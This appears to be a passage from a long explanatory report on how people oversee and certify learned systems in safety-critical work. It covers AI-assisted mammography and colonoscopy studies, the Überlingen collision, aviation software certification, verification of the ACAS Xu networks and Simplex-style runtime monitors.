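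The MASAI trial showed that interval cancers did not rise by more than the margin its designers had set in advance, even though most scans had one reader instead of two. It did not establish the 12% reduction described in news reports, because the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The higher share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. According to ecancer, an oncology news site, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers numbered 82 and 93. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with no reduction in interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised the share to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers would have surfaced more than two years later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The trial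 did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't separate the two groups.

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI proposed an answer and the person had to judge, case by case, whether to believe it. MASAI probably avoided the usual problem because a fixed rule turned the AI's score into a number of readers. The second reading could go where it was most useful without a radiologist having to decide whether to trust the score. If workload means the number of readings, MASAI's 44% cut leaves about 1.1 readings per scan, so roughly one scan in nine had a second reader.

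A low score also never cleared a woman by itself, because one radiologist still read the scan. This matters because the score is far from perfect. *Performance across different versions* used past scans to test the software version that MASAI used. The software gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45% of those that appeared later as interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans of the other cancers.

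That reader could see the AI's output and might have looked less carefully at a low-scoring scan, so automation bias was still possible in MASAI. The results suggest only that any losses from it did not outweigh the gains. Radiologists with AI did at least as well as radiologists without it, and most of the pairs in the meta-analysis likewise did at least as well as humans alone. Because the trial did not test the AI without radiologists, it is unknown whether they did better than the AI would have done alone. The design also can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the marks on the images.

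Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, protected the readers' independence more strictly. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists for discussion even when neither reader had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that this did better than two readers alone. The AI's result could add scans to the discussion but could not lead a reader to dismiss a suspicion. However, two people still have to read every scan, so this procedure lacks the saving in radiologists' time that makes MASAI's attractive where radiologists are scarce.

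### What happens to unaided skill

A person who checks an AI must be able to do the task without it, and may lose that ability through lack of practice. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this loss of skill, because doctors find polyps on live video and hospitals already record how many they find. AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

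Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after their centres had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

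If the fall is real, it also casts doubt on some of the trials that showed a benefit. A trial that compares AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by the same doctors will overstate the AI's value if working with the AI has made their unaided examinations worse. In the Polish data, the detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, which is higher than the unaided rate of 22.4% in the same period but lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had the AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance.

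The low rate with AI also suggests a different explanation, that busier clinics or a change in the mix of patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which might have shown which explanation was right. The average number of advanced growths, the most concerning kind, found per examination did not change.

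A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. Among inexperienced doctors it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for the patients they saw, the final rate was no better than the initial one.

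The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who expect to have the AI back soon may search less carefully without it, then recover the habit once it is gone for good. They would have lost vigilance more than skill. That is hardly less worrying for a workplace that uses AI most of the time, because an outage would put its staff in the same position as the Polish doctors, working for a day without software they are used to having.

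For beginners, training with AI may even improve later performance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but the study covered only six doctors. The evidence so far justifies measuring unaided performance regularly, but it does not yet show how large or lasting the loss of skill is.

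### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows explicit rules and contains no learned model. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. At the height the two aircraft were flying, it announces nearby traffic about 48 seconds before that point and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at about 35 seconds. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

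Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and under Zurich's control. One controller was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart, dealing with a late arrival on the second. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, according to the FAA's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and rang three times without getting through.

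The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the final minute before the collision. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated the instruction. The Tupolev kept descending, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the TCAS advisories.

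The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. By the time of the collision the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. A person who overrules one half of a coordinated instruction can make the other half dangerous, even if the alternative is sensible in itself.

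The controller did not have the information needed to see this either. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, while the controller was busy with the other aircraft. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own operator's procedures, so it would be unfair to treat the captain's choice as simple disobedience. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS. The equipment maker's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which some readers could take to mean that the controller had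 priority.

Better guidance had existed since 1997, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, issued training objectives that told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. ICAO reminded its member states of this in a 2002 letter. In a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, a Boeing 747 had kept descending on a controller's mistaken instruction while TCAS told its crew to climb. Three months after Überlingen, the German bureau asked for the international rules to give TCAS priority, and ICAO approved amended procedures to apply from 2003.

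UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of a rule that began as European law, now requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre in response to an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over. IFALPA wants crews to follow the advisory even when they believe they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one.

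Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so a person formally has the final say. In practice, rule-makers made the decision years earlier, because half a minute is too short for two crews and a controller to work out who is right. Automatic ground-collision avoidance systems go further and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

### What a real check requires

Reviewers need enough time to reach a separate judgement, and a lack of time is often the first reason a plan for human oversight fails. Planners who receive a SMART recommendation before departure may have hours to review it. In the 2026 eye-tracking study, readers spent 25 seconds on a mammogram with no AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more, so checking the software's suggestions took longer than reading without them. A hospital that buys AI to speed up reading but relies on careful checking for safety has to choose between speed and careful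 checking.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come through the AI. A radiologist who looks at the same image judges it independently but has no additional evidence, so if the image is poor, both may miss the tumour. An ultrasound examination or an earlier scan provides new evidence. Where no other evidence exists, readers can preserve some independence by recording their own opinion before they see the AI's, as ScreenTrustCAD in effect required. The AI then cannot shorten their search, and the hospital has a record of how often the two disagreed and which was right.

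Authority has to be clear before a disagreement happens. For most advice, this means a reviewer can reject it without asking permission or having to justify a delay. At Überlingen, the crew could have climbed but had conflicting instructions about whom to obey, so more freedom to decide would not have helped them. The law can require an organisation to appoint a reviewer for human oversight, but the organisation still has to decide what the reviewer may do and which source to follow when there is no time to talk.

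Regular practice without the AI keeps doctors' skills usable and shows whether they are declining. But if the AI really does find more polyps, patients examined on a practice day may receive worse care. Simulators and recorded cases avoid that risk, though doctors tested this way know that no patient is involved.

Experience of the AI being wrong is the hardest thing to give radiologists. At the rates seen in MASAI, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see about 40 women with cancer. If the AI misses 2% of those cancers, the radiologist will have less than one miss a year to catch. The rest of the time, agreeing with the AI will be right. It is hard to stay suspicious on so little evidence, and a supervisor can't tell from the records whether a radiologist is reading carefully or agreeing with everything.

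Hospitals could deal with this by mixing in old scans with cancers the AI is known to have missed, and revealing each test before anyone contacts a patient. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans. With 50 such cases a year, a hospital could easily distinguish a reader who catches 40 from one who catches 10, and could measure *d* instead of guessing that it is 80% or 20%. Reviewers should also know where the AI is weak, for example on images from a new type of scanner, so that they expect to disagree there and look harder. The bird experiment suggests that people contribute most where they know something the AI does not.

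### The case for keeping an imperfect check

Making the system fully automatic would remove a check that, though imperfect, still catches some of the AI's errors. In the example at the start, the reviewer accepts 80% of the AI's misses but still catches 36 of the 200 that occur in 10,000 dangerous cases. If those cases are cancers, the reviewer finds 36 that would otherwise have been missed.

The margin for this is narrow, however. The AI correctly raises the alarm in the other 9,800 cases, and if the person wrongly dismisses more than 36 of them, or about one in 270, the pair misses more than the AI alone. Designers can protect the benefit by letting the reviewer add alarms freely but requiring a second opinion before anyone cancels one. That would increase false alarms, which is acceptable when a false alarm means another scan but much less so when it means shutting down an engine in flight.

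A person can also notice kinds of errors that accuracy tests don't include, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient's name or a sensor reading that makes no sense in context. The flight controller who had the Shuttle's automatic limits disabled in 1985 knew something that the engine controller's rules didn't account for. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly gave people the same routine cases as the AI, so they could measure little of this benefit. The ability to catch such errors is a good reason to keep people involved even where they lower the average score, provided they have enough time and information to do so.

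An imperfect check does harm when designers expect it to catch more errors than it does. Suppose that a hospital would accept a miss rate of 0.5%. If their errors were independent, an AI that misses 2% and a reviewer who misses 10% would together miss 0.2%, well within the limit. But if the reviewer accepts 80% of the AI's misses, the true rate is 1.6%, more than three times the limit. The hospital may have turned down a better AI or a second reader because it thought it did not need one.

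Some tasks can do without a human reviewer. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its results. It found 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the targets the trial had set for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. The disease usually develops slowly and patients return for screening, so a later test can often catch the cases the software missed. In work where one missed case can kill within minutes, whoever removes the reviewer has to show that the software alone is safe enough, including in situations nobody thought to test.

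## Why not test or prove a learned model safe before letting it decide?

To show that a learned model is safe enough to decide without a human reviewer, its developers could test it until they know that dangerous failures are rare, or prove mathematically that it never produces a dangerous output. Each method works for some learned models, but neither yet works for, for example, a model that interprets camera images and whose mistakes could destroy an aircraft.

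### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation regulators expect each kind of failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from accident records, which at the time showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by faults in aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours from all systems combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them.

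Demonstrating such a low rate by testing takes an enormous amount of flying. If a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

e^(−*λT*)

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives *T* = 3/*λ*, or about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate those hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software would restart the count.

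Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that 10,000 copies of the system, running continuously, would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. This relies on the versions failing independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such low failure rates.

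Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found a similar limit in 1993 using Bayesian statistics. If testers know nothing about a system except that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. A million hours without failure give even odds for the next million, and almost no evidence about a billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

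Simulation can help because it can skip uneventful hours. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes tests of a new collision-avoidance system for airliners on simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. That is ten times the 3 billion hours needed, but the simulated encounters came from a statistical model built on over 12 million hours of European radar data. A kind of encounter that never occurred in those 12 million hours could still happen as often as once every 4 million hours. The model can combine familiar features in new ways, but it will not include a kind of event that was absent from the data unless its designers added it.

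Testers can save time when a system makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that they could reach the target in about 16 months if the system made only one decision a day and each decision took a tenth of a second to test. Collision avoidance updates its advice every second and flight controls run at least ten times a second, so testers would save little time on either.

### How conventional software gets approved

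Conventional software can't pass such a test either. Regulators approve it because engineers can inspect how it works. Software doesn't wear out as a bearing does, and a program either meets its specification or doesn't. Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence of correctness instead of a measured failure rate, and they accept DO-178C as the standard for that evidence.

Under DO-178C, engineers first write separate requirements for what the software must do. They break these into more detailed requirements, write the code, and record the links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves. They then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests ran (structural coverage).

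For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might shut down an engine if its temperature is over the limit and two sensors agree. One test must show that a normal temperature prevents the shutdown, and another must show that disagreement between the sensors prevents it. If some code never runs during the tests, the engineers have found a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for.

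The DO-178C process doesn't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A program can also meet its requirements when the requirements are wrong. The case for the method is that people can follow the reasoning from the requirement to the code, and that airliners have relied on such software for decades with very few accidents caused by coding errors.

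Reviewers have much less to follow in a trained network than in ordinary code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes where the certification process fails. The network's behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, also stops being useful. In ordinary code, different inputs take different branches, but every input to a neural network passes through essentially the whole network, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Developers also train the model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small onboard ones, where slightly different arithmetic can change its outputs.

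### Learning assurance

EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute: planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. Conventional methods still apply to the rest of the system.

For a model that finds the runway in camera images, developers would first define the operational domain, including the runway types, weather, light and approach angles. They would then show that the training images cover that domain and are labelled accurately. They would use a separate set of images, not used in training, to test generalisation, meaning how well the model performs on new cases. To test robustness, they would add noise, blur or glare to images and check that the model's output stays stable. Finally, they would freeze the model and check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like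 the one they tested.

These steps can catch many of the mistakes that make learned models fail, such as a training set with no snow-covered runways, but they don't remove the statistical limit. If the model makes no errors on a million independent test images, its true error rate could still be 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. At one image a second, that would mean an error about every 93 hours. Not every error would endanger the aircraft, because other software can compare each image with those before and after it. But successive images look alike, so the model may make the same error on all of them.

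EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", mathematical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) notes criticism that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all.

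The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are writing a joint standard for learning assurance, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first edition that covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. The first edition also excludes the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels, which depend on the worst effect a failure could have. The table gives the usual limits for large aircraft and the testing each would need by the 3/*λ* calculation.

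| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit, per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Covered by the draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | No |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | No |
| C | Significantly reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| D | Slightly reduced safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

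The committee presents the cut-off at level C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cut-off also falls near the point where testing becomes impractical. A hundred aircraft could fly the 300,000 hours needed for level C in a year, but level B would take the whole fleet of 10,000.

The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE first aimed to publish it by the end of 2025, then moved the date to June 2026 while the committee worked through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. The FAA's more basic reservation is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on evidence about the finished model. This worry is reasonable because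 a careful process can still produce a network with a dangerous flaw.

Regulators have begun with functions that can do little harm. The FAA agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Engineers can also check the network's answers against the existing algorithm it replaces, which needs more computing power. Most perception tasks have no such reference to check against.

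### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody thought to test. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which also includes the intended successor to the TCAS equipment involved at Überlingen.

ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to several situations with known probabilities. They assigned a very high penalty to collisions and a low one to unnecessary turns. A computer then calculated the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation and stored the results in large tables. In flight, the system looks up the current situation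 and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

The tables need seven inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. With seven inputs, even a coarse grid has a huge number of points. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a heavily reduced version still needs at least 4 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

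Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018). *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible values for the previous advice and nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 units. Together the networks have about 600,000 weights, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. In simulations, the compressed system performed as well as the tables.

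Simulation could not rule out dangerous answers in untested situations, so Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a program that could. It checks networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Once the on-off state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations that standard methods can solve exactly. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off combinations, a 91-digit number and too many for any computer to try.

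Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within a stated range that makes the network give a forbidden output. It first solves only the linear part of the problem, ignoring the on-off rule, and then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the repairs keep failing. The input limits often force a unit to be always on or always off, which removes many combinations at once. If the search ends without a counterexample, the property holds for every input in the range.

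Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the network never gives "clear of conflict" the best score when another aircraft is almost straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and approaching fast. They proved this for most of the networks. For some other properties, Reluplex found counterexamples or ran out of time.

A proof of this kind is much stronger than a test, but it covers only the property and the range of inputs that the engineers specified. Proving the ten properties does not prove that the advice is always right, and nobody derived them from the official standard for the system. The engineers also have to state the property mathematically. They can do this for "another aircraft straight ahead", which is a range of distances and angles, but nobody has a comparable definition of which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

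### What verification tools can handle now

Newer tools mostly work by calculating bounds. Given a range of inputs, they compute the lowest and highest values each unit could take and pass these limits from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest score any wrong answer could get, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at the same time.

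An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses bounds and splitting. The 2026 problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers. Proving the original ACAS Xu properties is now routine enough that MathWorks presents it as a worked example for engineers in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

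Proofs about large image networks usually establish local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular picture cannot change the network's answer. Proving this for a thousand pictures doesn't guarantee anything about the next picture the camera takes, and it doesn't show that the network's original answers were right.

The tools can be wrong too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing is a poor strategy. Rounding causes subtler errors, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds at every step. An output very close to a boundary can therefore fall on the wrong side of it. Under earlier rules, a counterexample could count even if it satisfied the stated limits only approximately, so in principle one tool could score for proving a property and another for a counterexample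 to it. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that borderline cases remain and describe neural network verification as an open problem.

### Using the networks only where they match the tables

ACAS Xu already has a complete specification, so Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, tried to show that the networks give the same advice as the tables, rather than proving a few sensible properties. Where they could not show this, they kept the tables.

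The designers divided the possible situations into boxes, using the grid values in the tables as the edges. A box might cover a small range of distances, directions and headings. For each box, they checked whether the table also gave every piece of advice that the network could give there. They first used a fast tool called DeepPoly, which can confirm agreement but cannot establish disagreement because it overestimates the range of the network's possible outputs. They then used slower, exact tools, including Reluplex, on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. If a box failed, they stored its table entries in a "safety net".

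In flight, a simple check finds the box that contains the current situation. If the box is in the safety net, the system uses the stored table entries, and otherwise it uses the network. This hybrid architecture uses explicit rules to determine before the flight where the learned model can make decisions, whereas a monitor during operation has to assess each situation as it arises.

The stored entries took up less than 0.2 megabytes, so the tables had to cover only a small part of the space. But Damour and colleagues simplified the problem to make the proof manageable, fixing both aircraft at constant speeds and considering only the moment when vertical separation is already lost. This left 304,000 boxes instead of nearly 37 billion. The exact tools took two to three days to process those boxes. At the same speed, all 37 billion would take several centuries, though engineers could divide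 the work among many computers.

Christensen and colleagues published a larger follow-up in August 2026. They used simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems and compared the networks with the tables at every grid point. The networks matched 99.65% of the horizontal entries and 97.77% of the vertical ones. The vertical networks gave about 800,000 wrong answers, and the designers stored the correct answer for each. Including the stored entries, the networks needed about 5 megabytes for the horizontal system and 223 megabytes for the vertical one.

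This method can make even a poor network safe by storing more of the table. But its guarantee applies only at the grid points. The system rounds the actual situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points, and nobody has yet proved that rounding gives equally good advice. The full ACAS Xu system would also have over 20,000 times as many grid points per network as the simplified one.

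Both designs require developers to have the right answers already. The tables took years of modelling and simulation, and the network only compresses them. If the tables are wrong about how drones move, or a sensor gives the wrong distance, the hybrid will reproduce the bad advice. When developers need a learned model because nobody can write down the right answers, as in recognising a runway through fog, they have no table to fall back on.

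### Pilots are not proved safe either

Nobody has proved that a pilot will make a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours, and pilots clearly make them more often than that. The crew at Kegworth, for example, shut down the wrong engine. Regulators still let people fly after some examinations and limited training, so it can seem unfair to demand so much more of a neural network.

The objection is partly right. If a model takes over a person's task, the person's record is a sensible standard, and it is much easier to test against. If pilots' mistakes in some task destroy an aircraft once in ten million hours, the fleet of 10,000 aircraft could show in one year, with 30 million failure-free hours, that a model does better. On American roads, where people cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, about 250 million miles without a death would be enough. A model only as safe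 as people would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, so a model would have to be considerably safer to have a good chance of passing.

Collecting those hours safely is difficult. An airline can run the model in the background while pilots fly, as NASA did with its vibration monitor, and compare the model's choices with the pilots'. This shows where they disagree, but not how a flight would have gone with the model in charge, because the pilots' actions determine what happens next.

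There are also reasons to ask for stronger evidence about a model than about any one pilot. A pilot's bad habit affects only that pilot's flights, but a flaw in a model is present in every aircraft that uses it, so if the model misclassifies a new kind of runway lighting, the error may occur in 10,000 aircraft in the same week. A second copy of the model can't catch the error as a second pilot could, because it will make the same mistake from the same data. An examiner who watches a pilot land in a crosswind can also assume a good deal about how that pilot will handle a slightly different runway, because people see and reason in broadly similar ways. A network that passes the same test may have relied on some feature of the images that the next runway lacks.

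In aviation, a second pilot, a controller or a collision-avoidance system can catch a pilot's error, so safety doesn't depend on pilots being nearly perfect. Treating a learned model the same way would mean accepting that it will sometimes be wrong and adding checks that don't share its weaknesses.

### Average accuracy and rare failures

A model can outperform people on average and still be less safe, because a high average can hide failures in the few cases that matter most, as it can in the sorting of safety reports. In the ACAS Xu tables, "clear of conflict" makes up 95% of the advice when aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, but only 15% when they are less than 5,000 feet apart, where a wrong answer is most dangerous. Damour and colleagues found that their networks became less accurate as the aircraft got closer.

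Suppose that one decision in 100,000 involves a real threat of collision. An update raises a model's overall accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, but its error rate in the threatening cases rises from 1% to 10%. This tenfold increase in dangerous errors lowers overall accuracy by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so the improvement in the other cases hides it.

Training can cause this sort of trade-off. Developers usually train a network to reduce its average error, so a rare situation has little influence on the weights unless they deliberately give it more. Julian and colleagues had to find the regions where their networks reproduced the tables badly, then change the training to improve accuracy there.

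A few hundred tests confined to threatening encounters would easily reveal a rise from 1% to 10%. Developers can choose those tests for ACAS Xu from the tables, which list the situations and the right answers. With a camera-based system, they have to think of the dangerous situations themselves, and any they miss will be absent from both the training data and the tests.

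## How do rule-based monitors keep a learned system within limits?

Runtime assurance allows a learned model to control a machine even if engineers cannot test or prove the model to the required level, provided that a simpler system can prevent its mistakes from causing harm. The simpler system only has to work out whether it could still keep the machine safe after the model's chosen action, not whether that action was the best one.

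### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for keeping a learned system within limits is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s for software upgrades. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes how to install new control software while a system is running, and demonstrates the method on a semiconductor manufacturing process. A trusted controller stays ready to take over because the new software may contain errors. A learned controller poses much the same problem, except that testing may never give engineers enough confidence to remove the trusted one.

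In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then runs through the list once to check that the items are in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct.

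A steering command is harder to check, because no quick test shows whether it is the right one. In Sha's solution, the system rejects any command that might take the machine beyond the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, and allows all others without confirming that they are right.

In a car with a learned controller, each cycle would run as follows:

1. The learned controller, which engineers treat as untrusted, proposes a command such as "accelerate".
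2. The monitor calculates the worst situation the car could be in by the next check if the command went through.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the car safe from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch disconnects the learned controller and connects the backup controller, which might simply brake.
5. Once the danger has passed, the monitor can return control to the learned controller.

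The monitor should require a larger margin to return control to the learned system than to take it away. Otherwise a car near the threshold would alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating, a fault engineers call chattering.

The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha's example is a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to remain safe however often the patient presses it. Aviation also used this design before learned controllers. The Boeing 777 has a complex normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one, which uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable.

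### Why the switch must happen before the limit

The recoverable set is all the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. A state includes speed as well as position. With brakes that slow a car by 5 m/s², a car 30 metres from a wall is recoverable at 10 m/s, because it needs 10 metres to stop. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres, so it has already left the recoverable set and will hit the wall whatever the controller does. A monitor that waited until the car was 30 metres from the wall would intervene too late at that speed.

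The monitor also has to allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. Suppose that the car is travelling at *v* = 20 m/s, the monitor checks every *τ* = 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller could accelerate at up to *a* = 2 m/s². The brakes slow the car by *b* = 5 m/s². The distance the car needs is

*vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / (2*b*)

The first two terms give the distance the car covers in one cycle of full acceleration, 2.01 metres. The car is then travelling at 20.2 m/s and needs another 40.8 metres to stop, so the monitor must act once the obstacle is about 42.8 metres away. If it used the plain stopping distance of 40 metres, it could allow another cycle of acceleration, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

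Checking more often helps only a little. With a check every hundredth of a second, the distance at which the monitor must act falls to 40.3 metres, because the car still needs 40 metres to stop. A slow monitor that checks every half second must act much earlier, at 54.4 metres.

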